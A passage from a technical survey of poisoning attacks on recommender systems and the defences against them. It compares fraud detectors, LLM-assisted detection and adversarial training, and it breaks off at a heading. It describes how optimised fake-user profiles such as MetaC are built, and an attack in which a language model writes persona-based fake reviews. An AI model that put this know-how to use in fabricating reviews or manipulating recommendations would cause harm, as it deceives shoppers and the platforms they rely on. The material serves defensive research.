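The tests used ratings from Yelp (32,393 users and 4,670 products) and Amazon ratings of films and television (12,630 users and 4,746 products). In both datasets, 30% of users counted as fraudsters. On Yelp, these were people with at least one review that the site's filter had marked as fake. On Amazon, they were people whose reviews had at least 20 votes from other customers, with fewer than 30% of those votes being "helpful". Users with more than 70% helpful votes counted as genuine.

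Zhang and colleagues trained the detectors on 80% of the labelled users and tested them on the rest. They compared detectors including OFD, another neural forest; DegreeSAD, which uses the popularity of the items a user rates; REV2, which repeatedly re-estimates users' fairness from items' quality and vice versa; and FAP, which spreads suspicion through the graph.

| Detector | Yelp precision | Yelp recall | Amazon precision | Amazon recall |
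|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAP | 69% | 1% | 53% | 25% |
| REV2 | 78% | 68% | 55% | 57% |
| DegreeSAD | 92% | 92% | 64% | 63% |
| OFD | 94% | 99% | 94% | 98% |
| GraphRfi | 99% | 99% | 97% | 99% |

GraphRfi also detected fraudsters with precision and recall of at least 96% when their ratings were rewritten to imitate random, average or love/hate attacks.

Its rating predictions held up better than those of seven other recommenders, including the 2007 factorisation method with M-estimators. On Yelp, its error was 0.8% lower than ordinary matrix factorisation's when the training data contained no fraudsters. As the team added the fraudsters back in five equal steps, the advantage grew to 1.1%, 6.5%, 10.9%, 13.9% and 15.5%.

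These results are weaker evidence about poisoning than they look. The Amazon labels are based on each user's share of helpful votes, which is also one of GraphRfi's input features, so the classifier could largely infer the labels from that feature. Unhelpful reviewers also aren't necessarily fake. The Yelp labels are more relevant, but a model trained on them learns to imitate Yelp's filter, including its mistakes.

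The evaluation measured robustness by the error in predicting genuine users' ratings, which can stay small even when a push attack succeeds. Including all the fraudsters gave an attack size of 43%, far larger than in any injection attack discussed so far. The rival recommenders also had no fraud labels to learn from.

### What happens when a fake user has the wrong label

GraphRfi needs a label for every user, but an operator doesn't know the labels of newly arrived attackers. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection*, Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2022) assumed that the operator had correctly labelled 30% of the injected fake users and recorded the other 70% as normal.

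They designed an attack called MetaC for this situation, which assumes the attacker knows the data and the algorithm. It starts with every fake user connected to every item, and gives each connection five probabilities, one for each star level. The attacker trains a copy of the recommender for a number of steps, calculates which changes to the probabilities would raise the targets' scores, makes those changes, and repeats the process. Each fake user then keeps the 15 most probable ratings, so MetaC optimises both the choice of items and their star levels. With an attack size of 1%, MetaC put its targets in 96% of top-50 lists produced by undefended matrix factorisation on Amazon data, compared with 45% for Huang and colleagues' attack and 42% for a random attack.

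MetaC also beat the other attacks against GraphRfi. Lai and colleagues tracked the fraud scores during training to find out why. Correctly labelled fake users kept high scores, but the scores of fake users labelled normal fell steadily until they were close to those of genuine users.

The joint loss explains this. Take a user who is labelled genuine and has an average number of ratings, and let $w$ be the user's weight and $m$ the mean squared error on their ratings. Their share of the loss is proportional to

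$$w\,m - \lambda \ln w$$

which is smallest at $w = \lambda/m$, or at $w = 1$ if $\lambda/m$ is larger than 1. Zhang and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 1 to 9. With $\lambda = 5$, a user labelled genuine loses weight only if $m$ exceeds 5, which means that their ratings are typically more than 2.2 stars away from the predictions. A fake user whose fillers stay near each film's average is nowhere near that limit, so the label alone is enough to secure full weight. The calculation lets each user's weight vary freely, though. In GraphRfi, the forest has to produce the weight from the user's vector, so resemblance to fake users with correct labels can still pull it down.

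The repaired method, PDR, treats labels as evidence that may be wrong. It gives a user labelled normal a 20% prior probability of being fake, and a user labelled fake a 1% prior probability of being genuine. A neural network estimates each user's probability of being fake from the prior and the user's behaviour, and this estimate sets the user's weight. The penalty for calling a "normal" user fake would grow without limit under a hard label as the model became more certain, but with a 20% prior, the part that depends on the label can't exceed $\ln 5$, or about 1.6, so strong evidence from behaviour can overrule the label.

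PDR also revises the priors during training, since otherwise the network's estimates eventually drift back towards them. If the estimated probability $q$ that a user is fake is above a threshold, at first 0.85, the prior $p$ becomes

$$p \leftarrow 0.95\,p + 0.05\,q$$

For example, an estimate of 0.9 raises a prior of 0.2 to 0.235. A similar rule lowers the prior when the estimate is below a threshold, which starts at 0.4. Both rules' thresholds become stricter as training continues.

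Lai and colleagues also added PDR to matrix factorisation and compared it with a version with the same detection network but hard labels. The table gives the targets' top-ten hit ratio under MetaC.

| Data | Attack size | No defence | Hard labels | PDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | No attack | 21% | 21% | 21% |
| Yelp | 0.3% | 34% | 26% | 24% |
| Yelp | 1% | 70% | 34% | 31% |
| Yelp | 2% | 88% | 40% | 36% |
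| Amazon | No attack | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Amazon | 0.3% | 35% | 26% | 20% |
| Amazon | 0.7% | 42% | 46% | 36% |
| Amazon | 1% | 61% | 56% | 54% |
| Amazon | 2% | 92% | 62% | 56% |

On Yelp, weighting users provided most of the protection, and the softer labels added only a few percentage points. So a model can learn a good deal about the other attackers even from a correctly labelled 30% sample. On Amazon, neither version did much against an attack of 1%. The Amazon figures may be unreliable, because a randomly chosen item out of 71,187 should appear in about one in 7,000 top-ten lists before an attack, but the study's figure is 18%. The study's labelling rule also counted half of the Amazon users as fake before the attack began.

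In GraphRfi, PDR gave the best protection of the defences tested, especially against larger attacks. Deleting the 30% of fake users with correct labels sometimes worked worse than keeping them, because the classifier then had no examples of the attack to learn from. This is a practical argument against detecting and deleting fake users before training, at least for a model that learns from labels.

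MetaC computed its profiles for GraphRfi and plain matrix factorisation, so these results don't show how well PDR would withstand an attacker who knew about it and included its label adjustments in the simulated training.

### Cutting off messages from fake users

GraphRfi reduces a suspected user's weight in the training loss, but that user's messages still travel through the graph. In the example with Alice, the fake users' messages gave the target its value before any training took place, so weighting the loss would not have prevented this.

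*Anti-FakeU* aims to stop the spread itself. It builds a second graph that connects users to one another, which makes coordinated behaviour easier to find, and trains a graph-based detector on this graph together with the recommender. It also creates artificial training examples, a technique called data augmentation. These can reduce the need for examples of confirmed fraudsters, but how well the detector works then depends on how closely real attackers resemble the artificial examples.

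In *Trust-GRS* (2025), Mu, Liu and colleagues classed *Anti-FakeU* as supervised for this reason and proposed a method that uses only the interaction data. They trained LightGCN on data poisoned by nine different attacks. In every case, the loss fell faster for fake users than for genuine ones early in training. They attributed this to the fake users being few and similar in structure.

This is nearly the opposite of GraphRfi's assumption that fraudsters are hard to predict. Both may be right for their own data, since GraphRfi's Yelp fraudsters were many separate people whose reviews had failed a filter, while Trust-GRS dealt with injected accounts that all served one attacker. The second situation is more relevant to poisoning attacks. *LoRec* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) raises a related objection to GraphRfi, that optimised attacks often use a poisoned model's predictions to choose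 what fake users do, which makes those users predictable by design.

Low loss is still not enough to identify every fake user. In one test, the 0.5% of data with the lowest loss was entirely fake, but the lowest 5% was 19% genuine. When Mu and colleagues deleted the data with the lowest loss, some fake users survived and the targets still reached people's lists, while the quality of the recommendations fell by as much as 41%. Trust-GRS instead uses the most suspicious users to find the target items:

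1. Train the recommender for five passes over the data and select the 0.5% of users with the lowest loss.
2. Rank the items these users share with PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's early search results, which here favours items connected to many of the selected users. Scale the results to run from 0 to 1, and treat them as the probability that each item is a target.
3. Estimate each user's probability of being fake by averaging the probabilities of all the items they have interacted with. This covers users outside the original 0.5%.
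4. Train the recommender again, multiplying every message by the probability that its sender is genuine.

A confidence threshold, usually 0.6, can round the item probabilities to 0 or 1. If the method identifies both fake users in Alice's example and reduces their weights to 0, the target receives nothing in either round, so its value stays at 0.

Mu and colleagues tested 12 attacks on three datasets with an attack size of 5%. *Anti-FakeU* reduced the targets' hit ratio to zero in 17 of the 36 combinations, and Trust-GRS did so in all 36. Many of the attacks had little effect even without a defence, and on two of the datasets none raised the top-50 hit ratio above 0.3%.

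A more demanding test used recommenders with contrastive learning, which compare altered copies of the graph and push the vectors of different nodes apart. Attacks on these reached hit ratios of up to 9.5%. *Anti-FakeU* sometimes failed to lower the hit ratio (in one case it was 9.0% before and 9.1% after), while Trust-GRS again reduced every hit ratio to zero. To do this, Trust-GRS had to change the contrastive loss as well as weight the messages. Weighting alone left hit ratios of 0.8% and 1.7% in the two cases where it was tested separately.

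Strong attacks on MovieLens got through without the threshold, but a threshold low enough to catch all suspicious items also flags genuine ones, and recommendation quality then fell by up to 31%. Like fake users, genuine fans of the same few obscure films could also be easy to fit and share many items. None of the 12 attacks was designed to evade Trust-GRS. Mu and colleagues suggest that such an attack might smooth away the differences between real and fake data, but they leave it to future research.

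### Asking a language model about a user's history

Trust-GRS handles unfamiliar attacks by using no examples of attacks. LoRec does use examples, but adds knowledge from a large language model, assuming that the model has learned some general idea of what suspicious behaviour looks like from data outside the recommender's own dataset.

LoRec works with sequential recommenders, which predict a user's next item from the order of their earlier ones. It prompts the language model Llama 2 with a list of the items in a user's history, with details such as title and category, to estimate how likely the user is to be a fraudster. It then converts the model's output into a vector $l_u$ instead of using the written answer.

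A second vector, $r_u$, comes from the recommender. For each item in the history, it combines the item's vector with what the recommender predicted at that point, so it contains information about how the user's choices differed from the predictions. A small network turns $r_u$ into a probability $p_u$ that the user is fake. Training this network has two main aims:

- Separate the real site's users from simulated bandwagon attackers, who number 10% of the users and never enter the recommender's own training data.
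- Make $r_u$ point in a similar direction to $l_u$, so that the representation also reflects the language model's assessment.

The network has to treat every user as genuine for this purpose, although some may be fake. A penalty on extreme probabilities keeps its predictions about users from becoming too confident.

LoRec then converts the probabilities into weights gradually. At each update, it compares every user's $p_u$ with the average over all users. Anyone above the average loses 1 point, and the rest share those points equally. With a running total of $\xi_u$ points, the user's weight in the recommender's loss is

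$$w_u = \frac{\sigma(\xi_u)}{\sigma(\xi_0)}$$

where $\xi_0$ is the starting total and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so everyone starts with a weight of 1. Suppose that a fifth of users are above the average at each update, which gives everyone else 0.25 points. Starting from zero, a user above the average in one of ten updates finishes with 1.25 points and a weight of 1.55. A user above it in nine of ten finishes with −8.75 points and a weight of about 0.0003. One mistaken suspicion therefore does little damage, but repeated suspicion almost silences a user.

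This works if fewer than half of genuine users and at least half of fake users are above the average. Zhang and colleagues prove that the fake users' average total then falls, provided that genuine users' probabilities cluster near zero with a long upper tail and fake users' probabilities do not. They observed such distributions in their experiments, but an attacker who could make fake users score like genuine ones would break the condition.

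Each attack in the tests promoted five very unpopular items, with an attack size of 1%. The Games and Arts datasets come from Amazon, and MIND is a set of news clicks. The table gives the targets' top-50 hit ratio, which was zero before each attack. "DP" is the optimised attack from Huang and colleagues, which the training examples did not include.

| Data and attack | No defence | GraphRfi (adapted) | Language model alone | LoRec |
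|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games, bandwagon | 0.90% | 0.90% | 0.24% | 0.11% |
| Games, DP | 0.46% | 0.51% | 0.32% | 0.10% |
| Arts, bandwagon | 4.08% | 3.54% | 0.68% | 0.44% |
| Arts, DP | 1.98% | 1.81% | 0.79% | 0.44% |
| MIND, bandwagon | 0.26% | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.01% |
| MIND, DP | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.05% | 0.004% |

GraphRfi had the same bandwagon examples but gave little protection, and against DP it did worse than no defence on two of the three datasets. This is probably partly because it was running outside the setting it was designed for. LoRec reduced the hit ratio by at least 77% in every row without losing accuracy. On clean news data, the recommender put the right article in its top ten for 11.33% of users with LoRec and 11.29% without it.

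*Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, attributes this ability to handle unfamiliar attacks to language models' broad knowledge. LoRec's ablation tests support a more limited version of the claim. When Zhang and colleagues removed the language model, LoRec still outperformed the best other defence. The language model helped more against DP than against bandwagon attacks, as the theory predicts, and larger versions of Llama 2 generally helped more than smaller ones. But the recommender's feedback was also crucial, and the language model alone did much worse than the full system.

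The attackers in these tests didn't know how the recommender worked and didn't try to fool the language model. Running a language model on every user's history is also expensive for a large site. Zhang and colleagues say that extending LoRec to ordinary collaborative filtering is harder, because the detector must learn from the simulated fraudsters without letting them influence the recommender.

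Later work has used language models at other points. SemanticShield uses one to examine suspicious users, and *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations* (2025) uses one to find abnormal item descriptions. *Retrieval-Augmented Purifier for Robust LLM-Empowered Recommendation* (2025) protects recommenders that are themselves language models. It builds a graph of items that occur together in other users' histories, finds the items in a user's history that fit badly, and repairs the history before the model makes a recommendation. This avoids retraining the language model, but it corrects the input for only one user at a time and does not remove what the model has already learned from fake users.

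Attackers can also use language models. In an attack called Agent4SR, a language model invents a persona, chooses plausible filler items, writes 10 to 20 reviews in the persona's voice and gives the target item the top rating. Such a profile could presumably get past a defence that relies on a language model. *TH-GNN* (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, 2026) therefore combines the text with evidence that is harder to fake convincingly one profile at a time. Its graph has separate nodes for users, reviews and items, and records a time on every edge. The detector learns different message-passing rules for each kind of connection, adds a language model's representation of the reviews, and uses the gaps between a user's actions to look for bursts of activity.

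Across four datasets and five types of attack, TH-GNN had an average F1 score of 0.87 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). Against Agent4SR it scored 0.825, compared with 0.716 for SemanticShield, and wrongly flagged fewer than 4.5% of genuine users, compared with 6.8% to 12.5% for the other detectors. But with a false-alarm rate of 4.5% and an attack size of 0.5%, nine out of ten flagged users would be genuine. The timing evidence also depends on fake accounts posting in a burst, so it doesn't help against accounts that post over several months.

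## Does training against simulated attacks make a recommender robust?

Adversarial training exposes the recommender to simulated damage during training, in the hope that real damage will have less effect. It does not try to identify fake users. Researchers use the name for two methods. One shifts the model's user and item vectors in a harmful direction and trains the model to rank items correctly anyway. The other adds generated users to the training data.

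### Shifting the vectors

Training against simulated attacks comes from image recognition. A change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier label a panda as a gibbon, so researchers began training classifiers on images altered in this way. He, He and colleagues (2018) adapted the method to recommenders in *Adversarial Personalized Ranking for Recommendation*. They altered the vectors that a collaborative filtering model had learned rather than its input, because the input is an ID number, and changing user 17 to user 18 gives a different person, not a slightly altered one.

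They first checked how fragile those vectors were in a matrix factorisation model already trained with BPR (the ranking loss introduced earlier) on check-ins from Gowalla, a location-sharing network. They measured ranking quality with NDCG, which gives more credit for relevant items near the top of a list. Moving every vector a distance of 0.4 in a random direction lowered NDCG by 1.6%, while moving them the same distance in the most harmful direction lowered it by 21.2%. At a distance of 1, NDCG fell by 55.4%, although the model still ordered nearly as many of its training examples correctly as before. He and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had fitted its training data too closely.

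Their remedy, adversarial personalised ranking (APR), adds a second term to the training objective:

$$\min_\Theta \Big[ L(\Theta) + \lambda \max_{\|\Delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\Theta + \Delta) \Big]$$

$L$ is the BPR loss, $\Theta$ contains all the user and item vectors, and $\Delta$ is a perturbation, or set of changes to those vectors. $\epsilon$ limits how far each vector may move, and $\lambda$ here weights the new term. An imaginary adversary picks the $\Delta$ that raises the loss most, and training then adjusts the vectors to keep the loss low despite it.

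Nobody can solve the adversary's problem exactly, but there is a good shortcut. Over a short distance, the loss is close to a straight line, and the direction in which it rises fastest is its gradient. The adversary therefore takes a single step of length $\epsilon$ in that direction:

$$\Delta = \epsilon\,\frac{\Gamma}{\|\Gamma\|} \qquad \text{where} \quad \Gamma = \frac{\partial L(\Theta + \Delta)}{\partial \Delta}$$

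For matrix factorisation we can write the step out in full. The BPR loss for user $u$ depends on the gap between the scores of the clicked item $i$ and the other item $j$, which is $m = p_u^\top (q_i - q_j)$. Starting from $\Delta = 0$, the adversary's three moves are

$$\Delta_u = -\epsilon\,\frac{q_i - q_j}{\|q_i - q_j\|} \qquad \Delta_i = -\epsilon\,\frac{p_u}{\|p_u\|} \qquad \Delta_j = +\epsilon\,\frac{p_u}{\|p_u\|}$$

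The clicked item moves away from the user, the other item moves towards the user, and the user moves away from the difference between them. Putting these into the formula for the gap gives

$$m' = m - \epsilon\,\big(2\|p_u\| + \|q_i - q_j\|\big) + 2\epsilon^2 \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $p_u$ and $q_i - q_j$.

Suppose that $p_u = (2, 0)$, $q_i = (1, 0.5)$ and $q_j = (0, 0.5)$, so the gap is 2. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the vectors become $(1.5, 0)$, $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$. The two item vectors are now identical, so the gap is 0. The loss on this triple rises from 0.13 to 0.69, and the size of its gradient with respect to the gap rises from 0.12 to 0.50. Ordinary BPR would widen the original gap only slowly from here, but APR keeps widening it until enough of it remains after the adversary's step.

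Training starts from a model that BPR has already fitted, since there is no overfitting to correct before then. Each step draws a triple, calculates the adversary's moves, and updates the vectors to reduce both terms of the objective. The extra gradient calculation roughly doubles the computation per step. *Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Free* (2023) later proposed SharpCF, a variant intended to avoid this extra computation.

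With $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$, APR improved matrix factorisation's accuracy by 11.2% on average across data from Yelp, Pinterest and Gowalla. On Yelp, the share of users whose held-out item appeared in their top 100 rose from 17.2% to 18.9%. Further training with plain BPR barely improved accuracy, so the gain did not come from training for longer. APR also made the vectors much less fragile. A perturbation of size 0.5 reduced NDCG on Gowalla by 26.3% after BPR training but by only 2.9% after APR training.

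That test used the same one-step adversary as the training. *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings* (2020) tried an adversary that takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. It tested APR-trained models as well as ordinary ones, because the earlier protection, which reduced the impact of single-step perturbations by up to 88%, might not hold against a better adversary. Multi-step methods could completely destroy a factorisation model's accuracy.

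He and colleagues designed APR to make a model generalise better, not to defend it against fake users, and they described research on profile injection as "orthogonal" to their own. Later researchers still adopted APR as a defence against poisoning, although poisoning does a very different kind of damage from the one APR simulates. APR's adversary moves every vector in a triple by the same small distance, whereas a push attack moves the target's vector a long way and leaves most others almost where they were.

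### Altered product photos

An attacker may be able to change a vector directly when the recommender uses pictures. Visual recommenders use a neural network to turn each product photo into a vector (a list of numbers called its features), and learn which features each user likes. A seller can alter these features without fake accounts by uploading a photo with changes that customers can't see.

Tang and colleagues extended APR to multimedia recommenders in *Adversarial Training Towards Robust Multimedia Recommender System* (2018). Their method, adversarial multimedia recommendation (AMR), trains the recommender against an adversary that perturbs image features. *A survey on Adversarial Recommender Systems* (2020) reports that AMR, like APR, can improve recommendations when there is no attack.

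AMR, which trains a recommender against simulated changes to image features, gave little protection against altered photos. In *Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (2023), its score on one accuracy measure fell from 0.3145 with the original photos to 0.0092 after a one-step attack on the pixels and 0.0000 after a multi-step attack. AMR perturbs features because this takes less computation than perturbing whole images, but a tiny change to the pixels can push the features well outside the range covered in training.

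Another option is to train the network that extracts the features on altered images. *An Empirical Study of DNNs Robustification Inefficacy in Protecting Visual Recommenders* (2020) found that this does not guarantee protection. The study measured how much the attacked product category appeared in people's top-20 lists. With AMR as the recommender and a one-step attack, this training reduced the category's score from 1.28 to 0.71 on one dataset but increased it from 0.31 to 0.43 on another. A network that classifies altered photos correctly can still give them features that change the ranking, because a recommender is sensitive to differences that don't affect the label.

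### Adding generated users

A defender could simulate poisoning more faithfully by repeatedly computing an optimised attack and training the recommender to withstand it, but this takes a great deal of computation. In *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) needed hours on a processor with 80 GB of memory to generate one optimised attack for a dataset of about 30,000 users, and several days for a dataset of 142,000. A defender would have to generate a new attack each time the model changed.

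In *Fight Fire with Fire*, Wu, Lian and colleagues (2021) proposed a defence that needs less computation. They agreed that perturbing parameters does not resemble poisoning, and argued that it works badly for models that fit existing data very well, because such models also learn the fake ratings in that data. Their method, adversarial poisoning training (APT), copies the way an attack enters the system by adding extra users while the model trains.

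Despite the method's name, these users do the opposite of what an attacker's would. An attacker chooses profiles that do harm, while APT chooses profiles that reduce the training loss. Wu and colleagues call them ERM users, after empirical risk minimisation, the standard term for making a model's average error on its training data as small as possible. If $D$ is the genuine data, $F$ the attacker's profiles and $G$ the generated ones, the objective is in essence

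$$\min_\theta\; \min_{G}\; L(\theta;\, D \cup F \cup G)$$

with the number of users in $G$ fixed in advance (50 by default in the released code). APR has a maximum in the place where APT has a second minimum. Training alternates between the two minimisations:

1. Keep the model fixed, estimate how each possible generated user would affect the loss, and choose profiles that lower it.
2. Add these users to the data and train the model on everything.
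3. Choose new profiles to suit the updated model, and continue.

The estimate in the first step is an approximation, which saves retraining the recommender for every candidate.

Adding users whose ratings fit the data well weakens an attack partly by diluting it. If most of the data is genuine, the added users will mostly resemble genuine ones, which leaves the fake users with a smaller share of the influence. The earlier example of a single film, which ignores the vectors and estimates only a typical rating, shows this effect and its limit. The 50 generated users all give whichever whole number of stars adds least to the squared error.

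| Existing ratings of the film | Mean before | Generated users' rating | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 genuine 2s and 5 fake 5s | 2.43 | 2 | 2.18 |
| 5 genuine 2s and 30 fake 5s | 4.57 | 5 | 4.82 |

In the first row, the generated users' ratings agree with those of the genuine users and remove more than half of the damage. In the second, they agree with the attacker's ratings, which the robust loss functions also favoured. In a full model, the generated users also affect a film indirectly, by changing other users' and items' vectors, so APT may do better than this on obscure items. But the example suggests that an attacker would do best to choose a target with very few ratings.

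Wu and colleagues proved that APT raises an upper bound on robustness to poisoning, and described this as the first proof that adversarial training makes recommenders more robust. A higher upper bound allows more robustness but doesn't guarantee it, so the main evidence is experimental. They tested five poisoning attacks on four datasets (FilmTrust, two versions of MovieLens, and Yelp) and found that APT improved robustness significantly more than the defences they compared it with. It also made recommendations more accurate in most cases.

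In a later paper, *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) were less optimistic about robust models in general, writing that such methods "struggle to enjoy both generalization and robustness". They proposed combining robust training with data cleaning, using three models that train together and improve each other's data. An attacker would then have to mislead more than one model, although all three start from the same poisoned records.

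### Why shifting the vectors might still help

Wu and colleagues' objection to APR is reasonable, but there is also an argument for APR. In the three moves above, the unclicked item moves towards the user, as the target item does in a push attack. Whenever training draws the target as a real user's unclicked item, the model has to rank the user's real choices above a version of the target that has already moved closer to the user.

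But the same procedure also applies to the fake users. In their triples the target is the clicked item, so the adversary moves it away from them, and training then pushes harder to rank it above the unclicked item. Both effects could be large. In the version of the Gowalla data that Zhang and colleagues used, if training draws one unclicked item at random for each click, it draws any given item about 18 times per pass through the data. An attack size of 1% adds at most 299 clicks on the target. We can't tell from this argument alone whether APR protects real users more than it helps fake ones.

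Zhang and colleagues analysed a simple model with one item, which each of $n$ users either likes ($r = 1$) or dislikes ($r = -1$). Each user's vector $u$ comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, centred on $\bar u$ if the user likes the item and $-\bar u$ if not. The item's vector $v$ starts as the average of $r\,u$ over all users. The recommender predicts that a user will like the item if $u^\top v$ is positive, and training minimises $-\sum r\, u^\top v$.

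They proved that, after the same amount of ordinary training, one adversarial pass leaves a lower probability of a wrong prediction than one more ordinary pass. A second theorem extends this to data with fake users, whose vectors may contain any values up to a fixed size. Both theorems assume that $\bar u$ is much longer than $\sigma$, meaning that fans and critics are far apart, and that the perturbation is not too large:

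$$\epsilon < \frac{\min(\|u\|, \|\bar u\|)}{\eta\lambda}$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the training steps.

The theorems are weaker support for adversarial training than they seem, because they also hold for a perturbation so small that it does nothing. In that case the adversarial objective is simply $1 + \lambda$ times the ordinary one, which has the same effect as taking longer steps. This particular loss has no minimum, so longer steps reduce the error faster. Two further theorems give limits on how much the error falls in each pass, and these limits depend on the factor

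$$\frac{1 + \lambda}{1 - \eta\lambda\epsilon/\|u\|}$$

With $\eta = 0.01$, $\lambda = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.5$ and a user vector of length 2, the numerator is 2 and the denominator is 0.9975. The longer step doubles the factor, while the perturbation adds about 0.25%. The perturbation's effect could build up over many passes, but we can learn little about the adversary from the comparison after one pass. Longer steps can't explain He and colleagues' accuracy gains, though, because their BPR model had almost stopped improving before they switched to APR.

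The condition on $\epsilon$ is also much looser than what works in practice. With the same $\eta$ and $\lambda$, it allows a perturbation up to 100 times as long as the user's vector. In He and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell sharply once $\epsilon$ exceeded 1. Because the simplified recommender has only one item, it also can't represent a push attack that moves one item past thousands of others.

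### Different perturbations for different users

The analysis did suggest an improvement to APR. Users with longer vectors can tolerate larger perturbations, and a larger perturbation is better up to the user's limit. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern in matrix factorisation under a random attack. For each of five Gowalla users, ranking quality rose as the perturbation grew and then dropped, but the perturbation size at which it dropped differed between users.

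Their method, PamaCF, therefore gives each user a separate limit:

$$\epsilon_u = \rho\;\sigma\!\left(\frac{\|u\| - \overline{\|u\|}}{\overline{\|u\|}}\right)$$

Here $\overline{\|u\|}$ is the average length of the users' vectors, $\sigma$ is again the logistic function, and $\rho$ sets the overall scale. With $\rho = 0.9$, a user with a vector of average length has a perturbation limit of 0.45, close to the 0.5 that He and colleagues recommended for all users. The limit is 0.66 for a user with a vector twice that length and about 0.24 for one with a very short vector. The limits change as the vectors change during training.

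Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) observed in *Improving the Shortest Plank* that an attack affects only a minority of users. They trained recommenders on poisoned Gowalla data for 300 passes and checked ten times whether a target item had entered each user's top 50. Most users were never affected, and very few were affected at every check. They argued that a perturbation large enough to protect the vulnerable users would spoil recommendations for the rest.

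Attacks reached users with a low training loss, whose behaviour the model had already learned well, more often than users with a high loss. This makes sense because a model that learns someone's connections to other users and items in fine detail will also learn the false connections an attacker has added. In one example, the vector of a well-fitted user had a cosine similarity of 0.76 with the target's, compared with 0.53 for a poorly fitted user.

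Vulnerability-aware adversarial training (VAT) is meant to give larger perturbations to users with a lower loss. If $L_u$ is a user's loss and $\bar L$ the average, the published formula is

$$\epsilon_u = \rho\;\sigma\!\left(\Big(\frac{L_u - \bar L}{\bar L}\Big)^{-1}\right)$$

This formula does not do what the accompanying explanation describes. A user with half the average loss gets $\rho\,\sigma(-2) = 0.12\rho$, and one with one and a half times the average gets $\rho\,\sigma(2) = 0.88\rho$, so the supposedly vulnerable user receives the smaller perturbation. Either the formula contains a mistake that was not present in the experiments, or VAT works for some reason other than the one given. Until it is clear which, VAT's results are evidence about the method but not about the theory behind it.

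The two studies used the same datasets and attacks, so we can compare their results. Each attack had a size of 1% and promoted five very unpopular items that no user would otherwise have seen in their top 50. The table gives the targets' top-50 hit ratio on Gowalla, averaged over five runs. DP is again Huang and colleagues' attack, and Rev is another optimised attack, which uses gradients to solve the two-level problem. The attackers did not know the recommender's design or parameters.

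| Recommender and attack | No defence | APR | VAT | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorisation, random | 0.148% | 0.201% | 0.121% | 0.070% |
| Factorisation, bandwagon | 0.120% | 0.184% | 0.101% | 0.064% |
| Factorisation, DP | 0.201% | 0.034% | 0.028% | 0.021% |
| Factorisation, Rev | 0.246% | 0.261% | 0.103% | 0.079% |
| LightGCN, random | 0.234% | 0.090% | 0.089% | 0.053% |
| LightGCN, bandwagon | 0.639% | 0.332% | 0.259% | 0.194% |
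| LightGCN, DP | 0.231% | 0.190% | 0.141% | 0.116% |
| LightGCN, Rev | 0.718% | 0.655% | 0.456% | 0.336% |

PamaCF had the lowest hit ratio in every row. Plain APR was unreliable. It cut the DP attack on matrix factorisation by more than 80%, but under the other three attacks on that model, the targets did slightly better with APR than without it. Those differences are within the variation between runs and may be due to chance, but they are no evidence of protection. They are also what we would expect if APR sometimes helps fake users as much as real ones.

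These percentages are small. Gowalla has 29,858 users in this version, so the random attack on matrix factorisation got each target recommended to about 44 people, and PamaCF reduced that to 21. The attack used 299 accounts. A defence that halves the success of a weak attack may not do so against a strong one. The strongest attack in either study was Rev against LightGCN on Yelp, where the hit ratio was 1.76%, or about 560 people per target. APR lowered it to 1.14% and VAT to 0.93%, or nearly 300 people.

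Researchers find adversarial training attractive because it needs no examples of attacks and doesn't discard any data. GraphRfi, another defence in these tests, learned from examples of random attacks. When it was added to LightGCN on Gowalla, it reduced the hit ratio of a random attack from 0.234% to 0.099%, but it raised that of a bandwagon attack, which was not in its examples, from 0.639% to 0.710%. A third defence removes clicks that fit a user's other behaviour badly, on the assumption that they are noise. Against Rev on Yelp, it raised LightGCN's hit ratio from 1.76% to 5.97%. Optimised fake profiles fit the model well, so this filter probably removes more honest clicks than fake ones.

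### Accuracy and robustness

In image recognition, adversarial training usually makes a classifier less accurate on ordinary images, and there are theoretical reasons to expect this trade-off. Recommenders have tended to become more accurate instead. The next table gives the share of each user's held-out items that matrix factorisation placed in its top 20, with no attack on the data.

| Data | No defence | APR | VAT | PamaCF |
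|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla | 11.35% | 13.06% | 13.42% | 13.48% |
| Yelp | 3.76% | 4.09% | 4.11% | 4.18% |
| MIND (news) | 1.20% | 1.22% | 1.26% | 1.30% |

Perturbing the vectors probably helps by preventing overfitting, which happens easily because these models have many parameters and few clicks per user. He and colleagues found that APR helped least when each vector contained few numbers, which leaves less room for overfitting. The improvement also depends on the recommender. PamaCF raised the Gowalla figure by 19% for matrix factorisation, but by 5% for LightGCN and 3% for a neural model. An operator whose recommender is already well regularised should probably expect a smaller gain than the first table row suggests.

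The trade-off returns when perturbations become large. Accuracy collapsed above $\epsilon = 1$ in experiments by He and colleagues, and PamaCF's accuracy gradually declined when Zhang and colleagues gave the adversarial term too much weight. In VAT's case studies, a uniform perturbation of 0.7 stopped an attack on a vulnerable user but worsened recommendations for another user whom the attack had never affected. Reducing the perturbation to 0.2 avoided that harm but failed to stop the attack. An operator therefore has to choose a perturbation size without knowing how strong the next attack will be, and can measure only the effect on accuracy.

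Recommendations should also be judged on more than accuracy. *Understanding the Effects of Adversarial Personalized Ranking Optimization Method on Recommendation Quality* (2021) examines APR's wider effects mathematically, and Merra's doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Machine Learning in Recommender Systems*, includes a formal study of how adversarial training reduces recommendation quality. Part of the reason may be that popular items are the clicked item in the most triples, so the extra term trains them most often and the model could end up recommending them even more than before. Average accuracy would not reveal this, because popular items are also the most likely to be correct recommendations.

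### Attackers who know about the training

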